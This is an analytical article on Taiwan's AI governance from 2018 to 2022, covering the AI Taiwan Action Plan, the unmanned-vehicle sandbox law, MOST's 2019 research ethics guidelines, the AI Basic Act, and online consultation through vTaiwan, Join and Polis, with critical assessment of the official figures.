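# Taiwan's AI governance, 2018 to 2022

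## The AI Taiwan Action Plan and the DIGI+ programme

Taiwan's government began treating artificial intelligence as a separate policy field in 2017. For the next five years it relied mainly on public money, non-binding guidance and consultation. The country had no general AI law until the AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The main spending measure of the early years was the AI Taiwan Action Plan (2018 to 2021), under which ministries paid for training, research, start-ups and the use of AI in industry, and companies had no new duties.

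Four bodies mattered for digital policy in this period. The premier leads the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, which approves national plans and sends bills to the parliament, the Legislative Yuan. The cabinet could approve a programme like the Action Plan on its own, but any accompanying change to the law needed a vote in the Legislative Yuan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funded academic research until 2022, when the government reorganised it as the National Science and Technology Council. The National Communications Commission (NCC), the independent regulator of broadcasting and telecommunications, had little to do with AI spending.

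Taiwan wanted a plan for industrial reasons. It leads the world in making advanced chips, and its officials saw AI as both a source of chip orders and a way to modernise the rest of the economy. MOST expected AI, fifth-generation wireless and connected devices to bring a new wave of demand for semiconductors, according to *Premier praises progress toward Taiwan's rise as AI nation* (2018), an article on AI Taiwan, the government's website for the plan. Strength in chips did not by itself carry over into software. In 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) still described innovative applications as Taiwan's weak side in *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a funding plan for AI in industry, and cited a 2023 ranking that put Taiwan only 14th among the economies likely to gain from AI.

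### DIGI+ and "five plus two"

The Action Plan came under DIGI+ (the Digital Nation and Innovative Economic Development Program), a wider programme that the cabinet launched in December 2016 and planned for 2017 to 2025. Taiwan Today, in *Cabinet approves plan to spur AI industry development* (2018), reported a budget of NT$170 billion (New Taiwan dollars) for purposes that ranged from online commerce to internet access. Chiu (邱, 2025), in *探究運用 AI 實現智慧國家之課責制度*, explains that the letters stand for development, innovation, governance and inclusion, and the plus sign for "upgrade". Chiu, an official of Taiwan's National Audit Office whose study concerns accountability for government AI, describes the Action Plan as the part of the DIGI+ framework that dealt with AI.

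"Five plus two" was the government's list of industries to favour. The five were biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, green energy, national defence, smart machinery and the internet of things (everyday and industrial devices that exchange data over a network). The two were the circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them, and a new model of agriculture. Premier Lai Ching-te (William Lai) presented the Action Plan as a way to speed up this policy. Under the plan, the favoured industries would supply problems for AI specialists to work on.

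### The research programme of 2017

MOST acted before the cabinet did. In August 2017 its minister, Chen Liang-gee, announced that the ministry would spend NT$16 billion on AI over four to five years, as The China Post reported in *Taiwan lays out NT$16 billion development plan for AI* (2017). He wanted AI research centres in place across the island by the end of that year.

*AI sets sails, propelling the Ministry of Science and Technology full speed* (2020), a review of the first three years by the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), describes the programme's five strands. MOST funded a cloud computing platform, the research centres, a "Moonshot" project on AI chips, workshops where people could build robots, and a public contest called the Formosa Grand Challenge. It also issued ethics guidelines for AI researchers in 2019.

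The computing platform ran on Taiwania 2, a supercomputer built for AI. In 2019 it ranked 21st on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest machines and 12th on the Green500, which ranks them by energy efficiency. The machine was in real use by March 2020, when about 300 projects from companies, universities and research institutes had used close to 10 million hours of processor time. The average was roughly 33,000 hours per project, equivalent to one graphics processor running continuously for nearly four years.

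The research output is harder to judge. MOST reported 353 joint projects with firms such as the chipmaker TSMC. It also reported training 2,482 young people, all with master's or doctoral degrees, in AI, chip design and professional applications. It had supported 1,849 papers, which other researchers had cited 1,437 times, less than once per paper on average, although many were very new.

Some companies felt shut out of research funding. *Taiwan Tests the Limits with Artificial Intelligence* (Taiwan Business TOPICS, 2020) quoted Yeh of the start-up aetherAI, who called it "a big misstep" to reserve this funding for academic institutions. His company could not apply for MOST grants because none of its founders was an academic at a Taiwanese university or research institute. MOST's deputy minister, Hsu, called the programme a good first step and pointed to the money that other ministries had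 added under the Action Plan. Yeh's complaint applies to the grants but not to the supercomputer, which companies could use.

### The five parts of the plan

The cabinet's Office of Science and Technology drew up and coordinated the Action Plan, while the ministries of economic affairs, education, labour, and science and technology carried out most of the work. AI Taiwan's *Cabinet plans to develop the nation's AI industry* (2018) sets out the plan's five parts, four of which include a measurable target or proposed legislation.

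The first part was talent. The office wanted to train 1,000 advanced researchers and 5,000 AI professionals by 2021. For research, it planned to pick fields in which a small economy could hold a niche and build a network of laboratories around them. MOST's research topics from September 2018, most of which started from hardware, give an idea of these niches: memory design, AI chips, security for connected devices, and systems for unmanned vehicles and augmented reality.

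A third part set a target of 100 AI start-ups, backed by government and private money, and sought to attract foreign research centres. The government would introduce founders to foreign investors and offer multinationals laboratory services, test sites and specialist data if they opened research centres in Taiwan, according to AI Taiwan's *AI International Innovation Hub*. The idea was that local firms would then find partners and customers nearby.

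The part on rules and test sites depended on Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan. By January 2018 the cabinet had already submitted bills on easier hiring of skilled foreigners, government information security, drones, and a regulatory sandbox for financial technology, which lets a firm test a new product for a limited time with some rules suspended. A sandbox law for unmanned vehicles followed later that year.

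The last area was industrial use, with a target of more than 100 AI solutions for the "five plus two" industries. AI Taiwan's *AI for Industrial Innovation* estimates 20 topics for each industry and promises small and medium-sized firms a one-stop service for using AI. The announced targets covered the numbers of people, start-ups and solutions, but not the share of companies using AI by 2021, which later became one of the government's two headline results.

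### How one scheme worked

The training scheme "Challenges from the Industry and Solutions from Talents" brought these parts together and ran its first round in 2018. On 24 May that year, Lai hosted a summit on AI training where Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several Taiwanese training bodies met more than 150 senior executives (AI Taiwan, *MOEA prepares for the new AI era*, 2018).

Companies submitted problems that their own staff could not solve. Teams from universities, research institutes, start-ups and the Taiwan AI Academy, a training school, then proposed solutions and built working tests of them with the companies. According to AI Taiwan's *Challenges from the Industry and Solutions from Talents*, 32 companies and other organisations submitted 53 problems in 2018, and 43 teams offered 64 solutions, of which 21, about a third, qualified. Well over half of the problems probably had no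 qualifying solution. At 21 a year, the scheme would have produced 84 solutions in four years, not far from the target of 100, and other schemes could have made up the difference.

The organisers highlighted three cases. The start-up iiNumbers worked with a Taichung hospital to find lung tumours in scans, and the organisers reported that doctors worked 100 times more efficiently and that the rate of correct diagnoses rose to 99 percent. Umbo CV cut errors in the reports from Shin Kong Security's cameras by more than 95 percent, and Shin Kong began testing the system outdoors. A third team identified eyeshadow colours in magazine photographs for the cosmetics app company Perfect Corp., with a match of more than 87 percent.

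These figures come without a test set or a baseline, and the medical figure is hard to interpret without both. If only one scan in a hundred contained a tumour, a program that never found any would still be right 99 percent of the time. The cases also make it unclear what "training" meant. iiNumbers was already a company when it joined, so for some teams the scheme worked more like a matching service between suppliers and customers than a way to turn beginners into AI engineers. The matching may well have been useful, and the teams also practised negotiation and project management, which university courses seldom offer.

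The same scheme included short courses for teachers. Google's teacher camps had 298 participants in 2018, and Microsoft's programme produced 50 certified instructors.

### Conflicting figures

Official accounts and news reports disagree about the plan's cost, its date and its largest target. The cost figures differ mostly because of rounding. Taiwan Today reported a total of NT$36 billion (about US$1.22 billion at the time). The AI Taiwan article of January 2018 gives NT$9 billion to NT$10 billion a year, or NT$36 billion to NT$40 billion over four years. CNA's *Premier vows to turn Taiwan into AI technology leader*, a news agency report from the day of the cabinet meeting, gives about NT$10 billion a year. Looking back in 2023, the government put the total at NT$40 billion.

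Tsai Zse-hong, the executive secretary of the Office of Science and Technology, said the Action Plan's funding would come from the general science and technology budget and from the Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program, a public works scheme. Because the plan drew on these wider budgets, its total does not measure new spending on AI. It is also unclear how much of that total overlapped with MOST's NT$16 billion.

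The correct date for the AI Taiwan Action Plan is 18 January 2018. Taiwan Today and CNA both reported the cabinet meeting at the time. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *AI Application Service Development Environment Promotion Program* gives 18 June 2018, apparently the wrong month. The ministry's 2025 funding plan dates the Action Plan to July 2017 in one passage and to 2018 in another. In July 2017 the cabinet held a strategy meeting on smart systems and chips, where government, industry and academics agreed to prioritise AI applications, and the ministry's staff may have confused the two events.

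The sources differ more seriously on the training target. The AI Taiwan article gives 1,000 researchers and 5,000 AI professionals, while CNA reported the same 1,000 researchers but 20,000 IT engineers for AI applications. *Taiwan's Board of Science and Technology announces ambitious plan for AI development* (DeAeth, 2018) also gives a figure of more than 20,000 specialists. The 5,000 and 20,000 figures would be consistent if the office meant 5,000 people a year for four years, but this is a guess. Anyone checking whether the government met its target has to choose between totals of 6,000 and 21,000 people.

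### What the results can show

The government announced the first plan's results in June 2023, along with a successor plan for 2023 to 2026 that aimed to raise the value of the AI industry above NT$250 billion. According to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*, the first plan had trained 33,000 people and had "contributed to" more than 48.7 percent of corporations deploying AI. The cabinet's science office also listed a Google initiative and a Microsoft research centre from 2018, and a design centre that the chip-software company Synopsys opened in Hsinchu in 2020. The reported results included no totals for start-ups or AI solutions, although both had been targets.

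The 33,000 people trained exceeded either version of the target. However, the office described them only as trained in "AI-related industries", and the Ministry of Digital Affairs later called them AI application talent. Neither specified a minimum course length or a required test, so the figure could include both a doctoral student in chip design and a teacher who attended a Google camp. MOST's 2,482 graduates suggest that the plan reached its goal of 1,000 advanced researchers, if the office counted them, but the office published no separate figure for that group in 2023. Unlike the earlier count, the ministry's 2025 plan includes a follow-up of trainees from its own courses for cross-disciplinary AI staff. It provides for a survey three months after they finish, when at least half should be in work.

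The 48.7 percent figure is weaker still. The ministry repeated it in 2025 without defining deployment, and in the same document put AI use in 2023 at 12.3 percent in manufacturing and 32.5 percent in the digital economy. For all companies to reach 48.7 percent, the remaining sectors, which include restaurants and construction, would have to be well ahead of the digital economy, and that seems unlikely. The surveys probably asked different companies different questions. Chiu notes that most large Taiwanese firms were already using AI while smaller ones lagged, so a sample with many large firms would give a high number.

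VentureBeat's *A quarter of Taiwanese companies are well into their AI journey* (2021) reports a survey from the plan's last year that also points to a lower level of serious use. Of the respondents, 67.6 percent could not get the data they needed for their business applications, a problem that more trained staff alone would not solve.

Even with sound numbers, it would be difficult to credit the plan with all of this. Microsoft launched its AI centre in Taipei on 10 January 2018 (Taiwan Today, *Premier Lai welcomes Microsoft move to set up AI center in Taipei*, 2018), eight days before the cabinet approved the plan. Lai cited the centre at the time as evidence that Taiwan was already attractive. Earlier government efforts, including MOST's programme, may have helped to bring Microsoft in, but the Action Plan cannot have. Google and Synopsys came afterwards, so the plan could have played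 a part there. However, Synopsys sells chip design software and had good reason to be in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, under any AI policy. Companies in many countries also took up AI between 2018 and 2021, and the government offered no estimate of how many Taiwanese firms would have done so without the plan.

An independent evaluation could have settled some of this. Tsai, Chou and Chuang (蔡, 周 and 莊, 2018) used the Action Plan as their case study in a journal article, *我國數位科技引領產業創新之現況與展望*, but Tsai is the official who presented the plan, and the article appeared in the plan's first year. In January 2025, three years after the plan had ended, Chiu wrote that its execution and that of its successor deserved an audit. He had gone to the Netherlands to learn how auditors there examine government AI. His slides from that visit include one finding from the National Audit Office's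 work on ministries' AI projects, that some ministries had not fully established the legal frameworks and supporting measures they needed. This finding concerns the rules around AI and does not show what the NT$36 billion or NT$40 billion bought. The data problem outlasted the plan. The Control Yuan (監察院), the state's watchdog body, conducted an investigation that ran through 2024 and found in its *調查報告* that the government had still not built a sound supply of text data for training AI.

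## The 2018 law on test sites and the 2019 guidelines for AI research

Besides spending money, the Action Plan aimed to ease the rules for testing new technology. In November 2018 Taiwan's parliament passed a law that let companies and researchers test self-driving cars, ships and drones in public places. The government suspended some rules for these trials, but the law imposed enforceable duties on each one. About ten months later MOST published guidelines on how AI researchers should work, which covered all AI research and carried no penalty.

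### The sandbox for unmanned vehicles

The Unmanned Vehicles Technology Innovative Experimentation Act covers vehicles, aircraft and ships that run automatically or by remote control. Parliament passed it on 30 November 2018 and the government promulgated it on 19 December, according to *國際無人載具法制趨勢及我國沙盒法規驗證* by the technology lawyer Wang (王, 2023). It took effect on 1 June 2019, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and applications opened on 25 October 2019. *The Experimentation Act and its Practice of Autonomous Vehicles in Taiwan* (Chang, 2023) dates the opening to October 2018, but the year is probably an error because parliament had not yet passed the law.

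The Ministry of Economic Affairs (MOEA) decides which trials go ahead. Applicants have included mapping and self-driving companies, the Industrial Technology Research Institute and National Cheng Kung University. Each must submit a plan that identifies the laws that would prevent the trial, describes earlier tests in simulation or on a closed site, and includes the consent of the test site's owner or manager. A panel of officials, legal scholars and technical experts then checks that the idea is new and that no agency could have approved it under existing rules. The MOEA has 60 days to decide once the application is complete.

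Parliament listed provisions that the MOEA could suspend in six statutes, which cover road traffic, highways, civil aviation, ships, seafarers and telecommunications. It also added an open clause for any other law that had to be set aside to develop unmanned vehicles. The clause does not cover civil or criminal liability, so a company whose bus injured a pedestrian could still be sued for damages or prosecuted. The rules against money laundering and terrorist financing also stay in force.

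The open clause allowed the suspension of rules that were not on parliament's list. One was the ban on dangerous driving, which appears in Wang's summary of the main rules suspended for self-driving cars. Other suspended rules covered phone use at the wheel, vehicle type approval and the licensing of passenger services. The phone rule was a problem because the safety driver had to stay in contact with a control centre. Chang's main example of a suspended rule is the requirement that drivers carry a licence, but Wang's summary does not include it, so most trials probably kept a licensed driver on board.

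Approval lasts for one year, and the MOEA can normally extend it once, for up to another year. It can be extended further, to a total of four years, only if the ministry responsible for the relevant law concludes that the law should change. Andrew Yeh, the cabinet official who drafted the Act, described the design to Li and Hwang of the technology newspaper DIGITIMES as "2+1+1": two years of road tests, a year of room for exemptions and a year for any necessary amendments. The time limit was therefore meant to put some pressure on the government as well as the company.

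During a trial, a human operator must have a continuous two-way link to the vehicle and be able to take full control at any time. The applicant must report monthly how often people took over and why, and must keep the trial's records for at least three years after it ends. After an accident, it must stop the trial at once and can restart only when the MOEA and the transport authority are satisfied that this is safe. Every plan must include insurance that meets the standard the MOEA sets by regulation. The licence-plate rules issued under the Act also require a certificate of compulsory liability insurance for each road vehicle.

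### The night bus on Xinyi Road

Taipei wanted self-driving buses because it was short of drivers at night. The city signed a letter of intent with Turing Drive in 2019, and Turing Drive applied to the MOEA. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the ministry held its review meeting on 3 February 2020 and approved the trial on 18 February.

Under the plan, the buses would use the bus lanes of Xinyi Road between midnight and 2:30 am for one year, at first at no more than 15 kilometres an hour. Turing Drive would map the route in detail and install equipment along it. Its engineers would start testing in May, and residents could ride from September. At both ends of the route, a human driver would take over and steer the bus back into the bus lanes.

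Public rides ran from 30 September 2020 to 19 February 2021 and carried 3,274 passengers, or about 23 a day, according to the city's website Taipei Travel (2021). The rides stopped a year and a day after the approval, which fits the Act's one-year limit. The city then announced another round from May 2021 to January 2022, with free rides early on Saturday mornings along an 8.5-kilometre route with 19 intersections. It reported 90 percent public approval for the first round. If the city surveyed passengers, this is weak evidence of public support, because people who book a ride on a self-driving bus after midnight probably already like the idea.

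The trial showed that the bus could carry passengers on a real road, but it could do little to ease the driver shortage while the law required a person to supervise every vehicle. Taipei had 3,900 bus drivers in 2021 and just over 3,600 in 2024. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in November 2025 city officials hoped to start a commercial service on a different route as soon as 2029 and were still waiting for the central government to settle technical and regulatory issues.

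### What the trials changed

Nine trials had reached the road by the end of 2020, according to the financial news site cnyes, and Chang counted 11, apparently in 2022. The MOEA's programme office (2023) reported in *沙盒實驗推動成果* that the total was 18 by November 2023, of which 15 used road vehicles, two used ships and one used a drone. The office also reported about 48,000 kilometres of self-driving and 51,000 passenger rides. The distance is small for four years of trials, since one busy taxi could cover it in a year or so.

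The monthly reports did help explain why people had to take over. The vehicles' technology accounted for 54.5 percent of takeovers, split between poor decisions or control and failures to recognise signals or surroundings. Illegally parked vehicles and other obstacles accounted for another 29.5 percent, a problem that better software can only partly solve. The office gave these shares without the total number of takeovers, so they do not show how often the vehicles needed help per kilometre or whether the vehicles improved.

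Permanent rules came more slowly. The office used the trials to identify eight areas for reform, including whether the legal term "driver" should cover an automated system and whether a software update counts as altering a vehicle. These were still proposals in November 2023. Wen and colleagues (温, 2023), who reviewed the first four years for the MOEA in *沙盒實驗樣態分析*, found that drones had moved furthest towards regular use, while cars had made limited progress and ships had received little attention. The sandbox contributed little to the drones' progress, because most drone tests went through a separate chapter of the civil aviation law. For cars, the next step was a trial on Provincial Highway 61, but the operator had suspended it after an accident by July 2024, when Wen and colleagues published *自駕運輸服務的社經影響與效益評估指標*.

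Chang considers the results very good and cites a 2020 KPMG index that ranked Taiwan 13th of 30 countries for readiness. The index measured policy, technology, infrastructure and public acceptance in the scheme's first year, so it does not show what the trials achieved. Chang more convincingly criticizes Taiwan for not amending its traffic laws, as other countries had begun to do, and for not fully establishing ethical norms for self-driving vehicles. Yeh's design was based on the assumption that testing would lead to legal change, but the Act does not require a ministry to propose an amendment when a trial ends.

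### The eight guidelines for researchers

MOST published its guidelines for AI research and development on 23 September 2019, after working on them with four universities, Taiwan News reported. They set out three core values. AI should be human-centred, so that it respects human dignity and rights. It should support sustainable development by balancing economic growth with social progress and environmental protection. It should reflect diversity and inclusion, for which MOST wanted a dialogue across disciplines, according to DIGITIMES.

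Eight guidelines follow from these values, and five of them are fairly general:

- **Common good and well-being:** researchers should seek benefits for people, society and the environment together.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** they should avoid prejudice in hardware, software, algorithms and the decisions that result.
- **Safety:** they should make systems robust and secure, and monitor their risks.
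- **Privacy and data governance:** they should follow the law on personal data and manage such data properly.
- **Accountability and communication:** they should set up ways to explain decisions and to hear from the people affected.

Under the guideline on autonomy and control, AI is an aid to human decisions, and developers should leave people with complete and effective control. In a hospital, for example, a doctor should be able to reject a program's diagnosis. But a doctor who has ten seconds for each scan may accept whatever the program suggests, so the ability to reject a diagnosis doesn't guarantee effective control. The vehicle law is more concrete, requiring a working link to the operator and a monthly count of takeovers.

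The guideline on transparency and traceability came closest to an instruction that someone could check. Chen Liang-gee, the minister, asked research teams to keep their source code and training materials so that others could trace the work, according to AI Taiwan's *Ministry releases guidelines for AI research*. The guideline also covers records of how a team collected and labelled its data. If a program for reading scans often misses tumours in older women, the team may have had too few scans from older women, doctors may have labelled those scans wrongly, or the code may contain an error. An investigator needs the data, the labels and the code to find out which.

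Chen went further in an interview or speech reported by Radio Taiwan International. Lin (2019) wrote in *Taiwan first in world to set R&D guidelines for AI* that all the information collected while an AI system learns must be preserved in full and its source must be clear. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the guideline on privacy. A team that keeps every patient record indefinitely makes its work easier to check, but a data breach would expose more records. Researchers would have needed rules on how long to keep personal data and who could see it.

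Explainability is a separate guideline because a complete record does not help most people. A patient, for example, cannot learn much from a model's millions of numerical settings. Under the guideline, researchers are therefore expected to balance accuracy against explainability and to explain results afterwards in words, pictures or examples that users and affected people can follow. The guideline does not specify how much accuracy a team should give up. It also includes no test of whether an explanation produced afterwards matches how the model reached its result, and an explanation can sound convincing even when it does not match.

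### Borrowed principles and the claim to be first

Most of the ideas in the Taiwanese guidelines were familiar by September 2019. The European Commission's expert group had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April, and Tsai Fu-chang (蔡甫昌) discusses them alongside MOST's text in *人工智慧醫療應用與倫理準則*, an article on medical AI. All seven European requirements have a counterpart in the Taiwanese list, and "Privacy and data governance" has the same title in both. The European group put traceability, explainability and communication under transparency, while MOST gave explainability its own guideline and put communication under accountability.

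The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that also cover well-being, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. A few months earlier, the engineering association IEEE had published *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has principles on human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability. Taiwan belongs to neither the European Union nor the OECD, so using the same vocabulary was an easy way to keep its researchers' work consistent with that of foreign partners. MOST's main contribution was to turn general AI principles into advice for researchers.

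Lin reported that the guidelines were the world's first for AI research and development, but Japan had a strong earlier claim. In July 2017 an expert conference convened by its communications ministry published draft AI research and development guidelines for international discussion. They set out nine principles for developers, including transparency, controllability, safety, privacy and accountability. Taiwan could at most claim that its text was finished while Japan's was a draft, which is a small difference because neither was binding.

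### Whether anyone had to follow them

DataGuidance, a legal information service, classes the guidelines as soft law, meaning official guidance without penalties. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2022 Comparisons* (2022) describes the core values as principles for people working with AI to keep in mind, and reports finding no law in Taiwan made specifically for AI. But Chang calls the vehicle law Taiwan's first AI legislation. The disagreement is about whether to label the vehicle law an AI law, because it also covers machines that a person steers remotely.

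MOST did have leverage over researchers, since it funded much of their work. Its grant rules for AI research centres, revised in July 2019, let it cut a project's funding or ask for a new leader after regular reviews. The reviews covered progress, results, the use of money and staff, technical breakthroughs and the host institution's support, but not ethics. The rules were two months older than the guidelines, so this omission does not prove that MOST later ignored the guidelines. However, no researcher is publicly known to have lost a grant for breaching them. Lawmakers' reported doubts in September 2019 were instead about whether MOST had prepared enough people for an expected 100,000 AI jobs.

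There was a reasonable case for soft law in 2019. AI research ranged from chip design to medical imaging, and a detailed rule that suited one field could have been useless in another. MOST could publish guidance without waiting for parliament and revise it as the technology changed. Many projects would never leave the laboratory, so the harm from a poorly explained model was often small. Chang similarly argues that research on self-driving vehicles should comply with basic ethics, but that the rules should not be strict enough to hold back development.

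Researchers under pressure to publish had little reason to spend time on records that nobody would inspect. The guidelines also focused on AI developers, although much of the harm depends on its users. A bank that bought a foreign program to assess loans did not need a MOST grant, so it had no reason to fear losing one. People treated unfairly by such a program gained no new right to complain.

These arguments apply more to some of the eight guidelines than to others. A binding rule on the common good, or even on explainability, would have been difficult to write. But MOST could have made record-keeping a condition of its grants, with exceptions for sensitive data, and checked it during its existing reviews. The vehicle law, passed the year before, already required record-keeping in every trial.

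### From guidelines to the AI Basic Act

Legislators began proposing AI bills in 2019, according to DataGuidance, but none had become law by the end of 2022. The National Science and Technology Council, MOST's successor, later drafted an AI Basic Act. Parliament passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and it came into force on 14 January 2026.

The wording given in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) shows that the draft's seven principles came from the 2019 guidelines. Fairness and non-discrimination kept its title, and privacy and data governance barely changed. The drafters combined sustainable development, a core value in 2019, with well-being in a single principle, and renamed safety "information security and safety". They also merged transparency with explainability, which reduced the number of principles from eight to seven.

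The terms "common good", "control", "traceability" and "communication" disappeared from the titles. Both lists draw on the same international vocabulary, so they would probably be somewhat alike even if the council had started afresh. Still, the loss of traceability is notable because it was the concrete request in the 2019 text.

The larger change is that the draft law gave most of its duties to the government, whereas MOST had addressed researchers. According to *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act*, a summary by the law firm TIPLO, the draft required agencies to set up mechanisms for responsibility in the use of AI and to help workers who lost their jobs to it. Chambers found that the draft did not seem to set specific mandatory requirements for companies and researchers.

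Like the guidelines, the Act is therefore open to the objection that a person harmed by an AI system cannot do much with a list of principles. A basic act in Taiwan is a framework that ministries and parliament are supposed to fill in with more specific laws, and the Act does give the principles a legal standing they lacked in 2019. However, the vehicle law also relied on later amendments, and five years after it passed, the government was still discussing how to define "driver".

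## Audrey Tang and online public consultation

Officials drew up the Action Plan and the vehicle law, and universities helped MOST with the 2019 guidelines. Taiwan was better known abroad for online consultation, in which the public helped work out rules for new technology. The main tools dated from 2015 and 2016, and their best-known advocate was Audrey Tang, a programmer who joined the cabinet in 2016. The consultations found common ground on some disputed questions, but the government was free to ignore the results.

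### From the 2014 protests to the cabinet

According to a 2016 interview on archive.tw, Tang began working with internet technology in 1993, started several companies, and retired in 2013 to work full-time on civic technology (software for public purposes). Tang was a prominent member of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists founded in 2012. Its members took data from government websites, whose addresses usually end in gov.tw, and published easier-to-use versions at g0v.tw. Some of these versions drew more visitors than the originals, and a few ministers adopted the designs, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang wrote with the economist Glen Weyl.

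In March 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for 24 days to stop a trade agreement with China. They argued that the government had pushed it forward without proper scrutiny. The occupation was later called the Sunflower Movement. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes how Audrey Tang used network cables to connect the occupiers to the internet and broadcast their discussions.

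The government then looked for a better way to talk to young people, and the cabinet member Jaclyn Tsai recruited Tang as a "reverse mentor", a young adviser to a minister. According to Participedia, Tsai went to a g0v hackathon, where volunteers build software together, in December 2014 and asked for a platform for the whole country to discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan.

President Tsai Ing-wen took office in May 2016, and Tang joined her government that October as a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who does not head a ministry. Tang was responsible for open government, social innovation and youth participation, and set up a small office, the Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS). In a January 2020 conversation on archive.tw, Tang said the job's main function for vTaiwan was to get the right officials to attend. Tang went to only about one in ten of the volunteers'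 meetings.

Tang also spoke of holding a "binding power" to make the government respond to vTaiwan. A bill on digital communications would have made responding a legal duty, but parliament did not pass it, so a response depended on having a minister who cared. vTaiwan had no such minister between May and October 2016, and Tang said it survived partly because members of parliament kept asking the premier about it.

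### vTaiwan, Join and the participation officers

Volunteers from g0v run vTaiwan, mostly through a dinner meeting every Wednesday. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. The volunteers first define the problem with officials and find the people it affects. Next they collect opinions online, often with the program Polis, before bringing the main parties together in a meeting that anyone can watch. The government then decides whether to draft a rule or a bill. *vTaiwan*, a study Tang co-wrote with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, describes the aim as "rough consensus". Most cases concerned the digital economy.

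Join is a government platform that the National Development Council, a planning agency, opened in February 2015 for petitions, comments on draft policies and the tracking of public projects. If a petition gathers 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible agency has to answer within two months, although it can reject the request. One petition to allow wider sales of menstrual cups gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. By June 2022 people had submitted 13,853 proposals, and 289 of them, about 2 percent, had reached the threshold.

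Join reached far more people than vTaiwan. Tang said it had received more than 10 million visitors by January 2020, in a country of 23 million, though many of them probably never signed anything. Its active users were not typical of the population. In a 2020 government survey, 82.6 percent of them were between 20 and 49 years old and 75.6 percent had at least a bachelor's degree.

The participation officers are civil servants who connect petitions to the ministries. Premier Lin Chuan approved the idea in November 2016 and told every agency to appoint at least one, and the network eventually covered 32 ministries. Each month the officers vote on which petitions deserve a workshop with the petitioners, outside experts and all the agencies involved. In the best-known case, a citizen complained that the tax-filing software was "user-hostile", and officials redesigned it with citizens and professional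 designers before the next tax year. According to Berman and colleagues, the redesign cut the time needed from hours to minutes.

Lin helped to found PDIS, so their account is partly an insider's, but they are open about the network's limits. They think it works best on problems that are not heavily disputed or have no single agency in charge. The officers also choose the cases, so an embarrassing petition can reach 5,000 signatures and still get only a written reply.

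The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes vTaiwan on its page *vTaiwan* as a PDIS project in which officials must take part. This seems to confuse vTaiwan with the participation officers.

### How Polis ranks statements

A Polis conversation starts with a topic and a few short statements from the organisers. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. Tang thought that removing the reply button gave trolls much less reason to take part.

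*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software calculates its results. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, and fills in the average vote for any statement a person has not seen. It then reduces the table of votes to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the people into two to five groups. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, because these people would all bunch up in the middle of the map.

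Polis does not analyze the text of the statements, so it works in any language. It also gives each statement a group-consensus score. For each group, the software divides the number of agree votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results for all the groups to get the score. Adding one and two gives a statement without votes a starting value of 50 percent in each group and keeps the first few votes from pushing that value to 0 or 100 percent.

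Suppose a group of 90 people and a group of 10 vote on two statements. In the larger group, 85 people agree with statement A, but only 2 do in the smaller group. Statement B has the support of 60 people in the larger group and 8 in the smaller one.

- **Statement A:** (85 + 1)/(90 + 2) × (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.935 × 0.25, or about 0.23
- **Statement B:** (60 + 1)/(90 + 2) × (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.663 × 0.75, or about 0.50

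B ranks above A, despite having 68 supporters to A's 87, because the small group counts as much as the large one. A majority therefore cannot get a high score by outvoting everyone else. This makes the method attractive to a government that wants a rule both sides can accept.

However, the ranking depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. If it had split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them, A would have scored about 0.73 and B about 0.45.

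Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found that this problem occurs in practice. He collected the votes from 119 Polis conversations around the world and was able to recalculate the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them. His number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive, and nobody can reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Gelauff doesn't claim that his groups are more correct, but he advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting ends.

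He also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that compared ways of summarising a debate. Participants felt that a summary based on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, represented them better than the Polis summary did.

### The Uber consultation

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with taxi companies. In the summer of 2015 vTaiwan ran a four-week Polis survey on UberX, the company's service with private drivers. Gelauff dates the consultation to 2018, but a transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that the public meeting took place on 27 August 2015.

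The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers, and used Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. Small and colleagues, who include the makers of Polis, count close to 2,000 participants, about 100 of whom wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people with few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. Other accounts give higher participant totals, from 3,000 in Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* to more than 4,500 in one by the Bertelsmann Stiftung. These may include people who looked at the survey but hardly voted.

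Polis found two groups, one for Uber and one against. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the group against was at first about twice as large. Participants then began to write statements that could win votes from both sides, and seven of these statements gained almost universal support. They included calls for fair regulation, the registration of private passenger vehicles, and permission for drivers to work for several fleets. Both groups also wanted drivers to have liability insurance.

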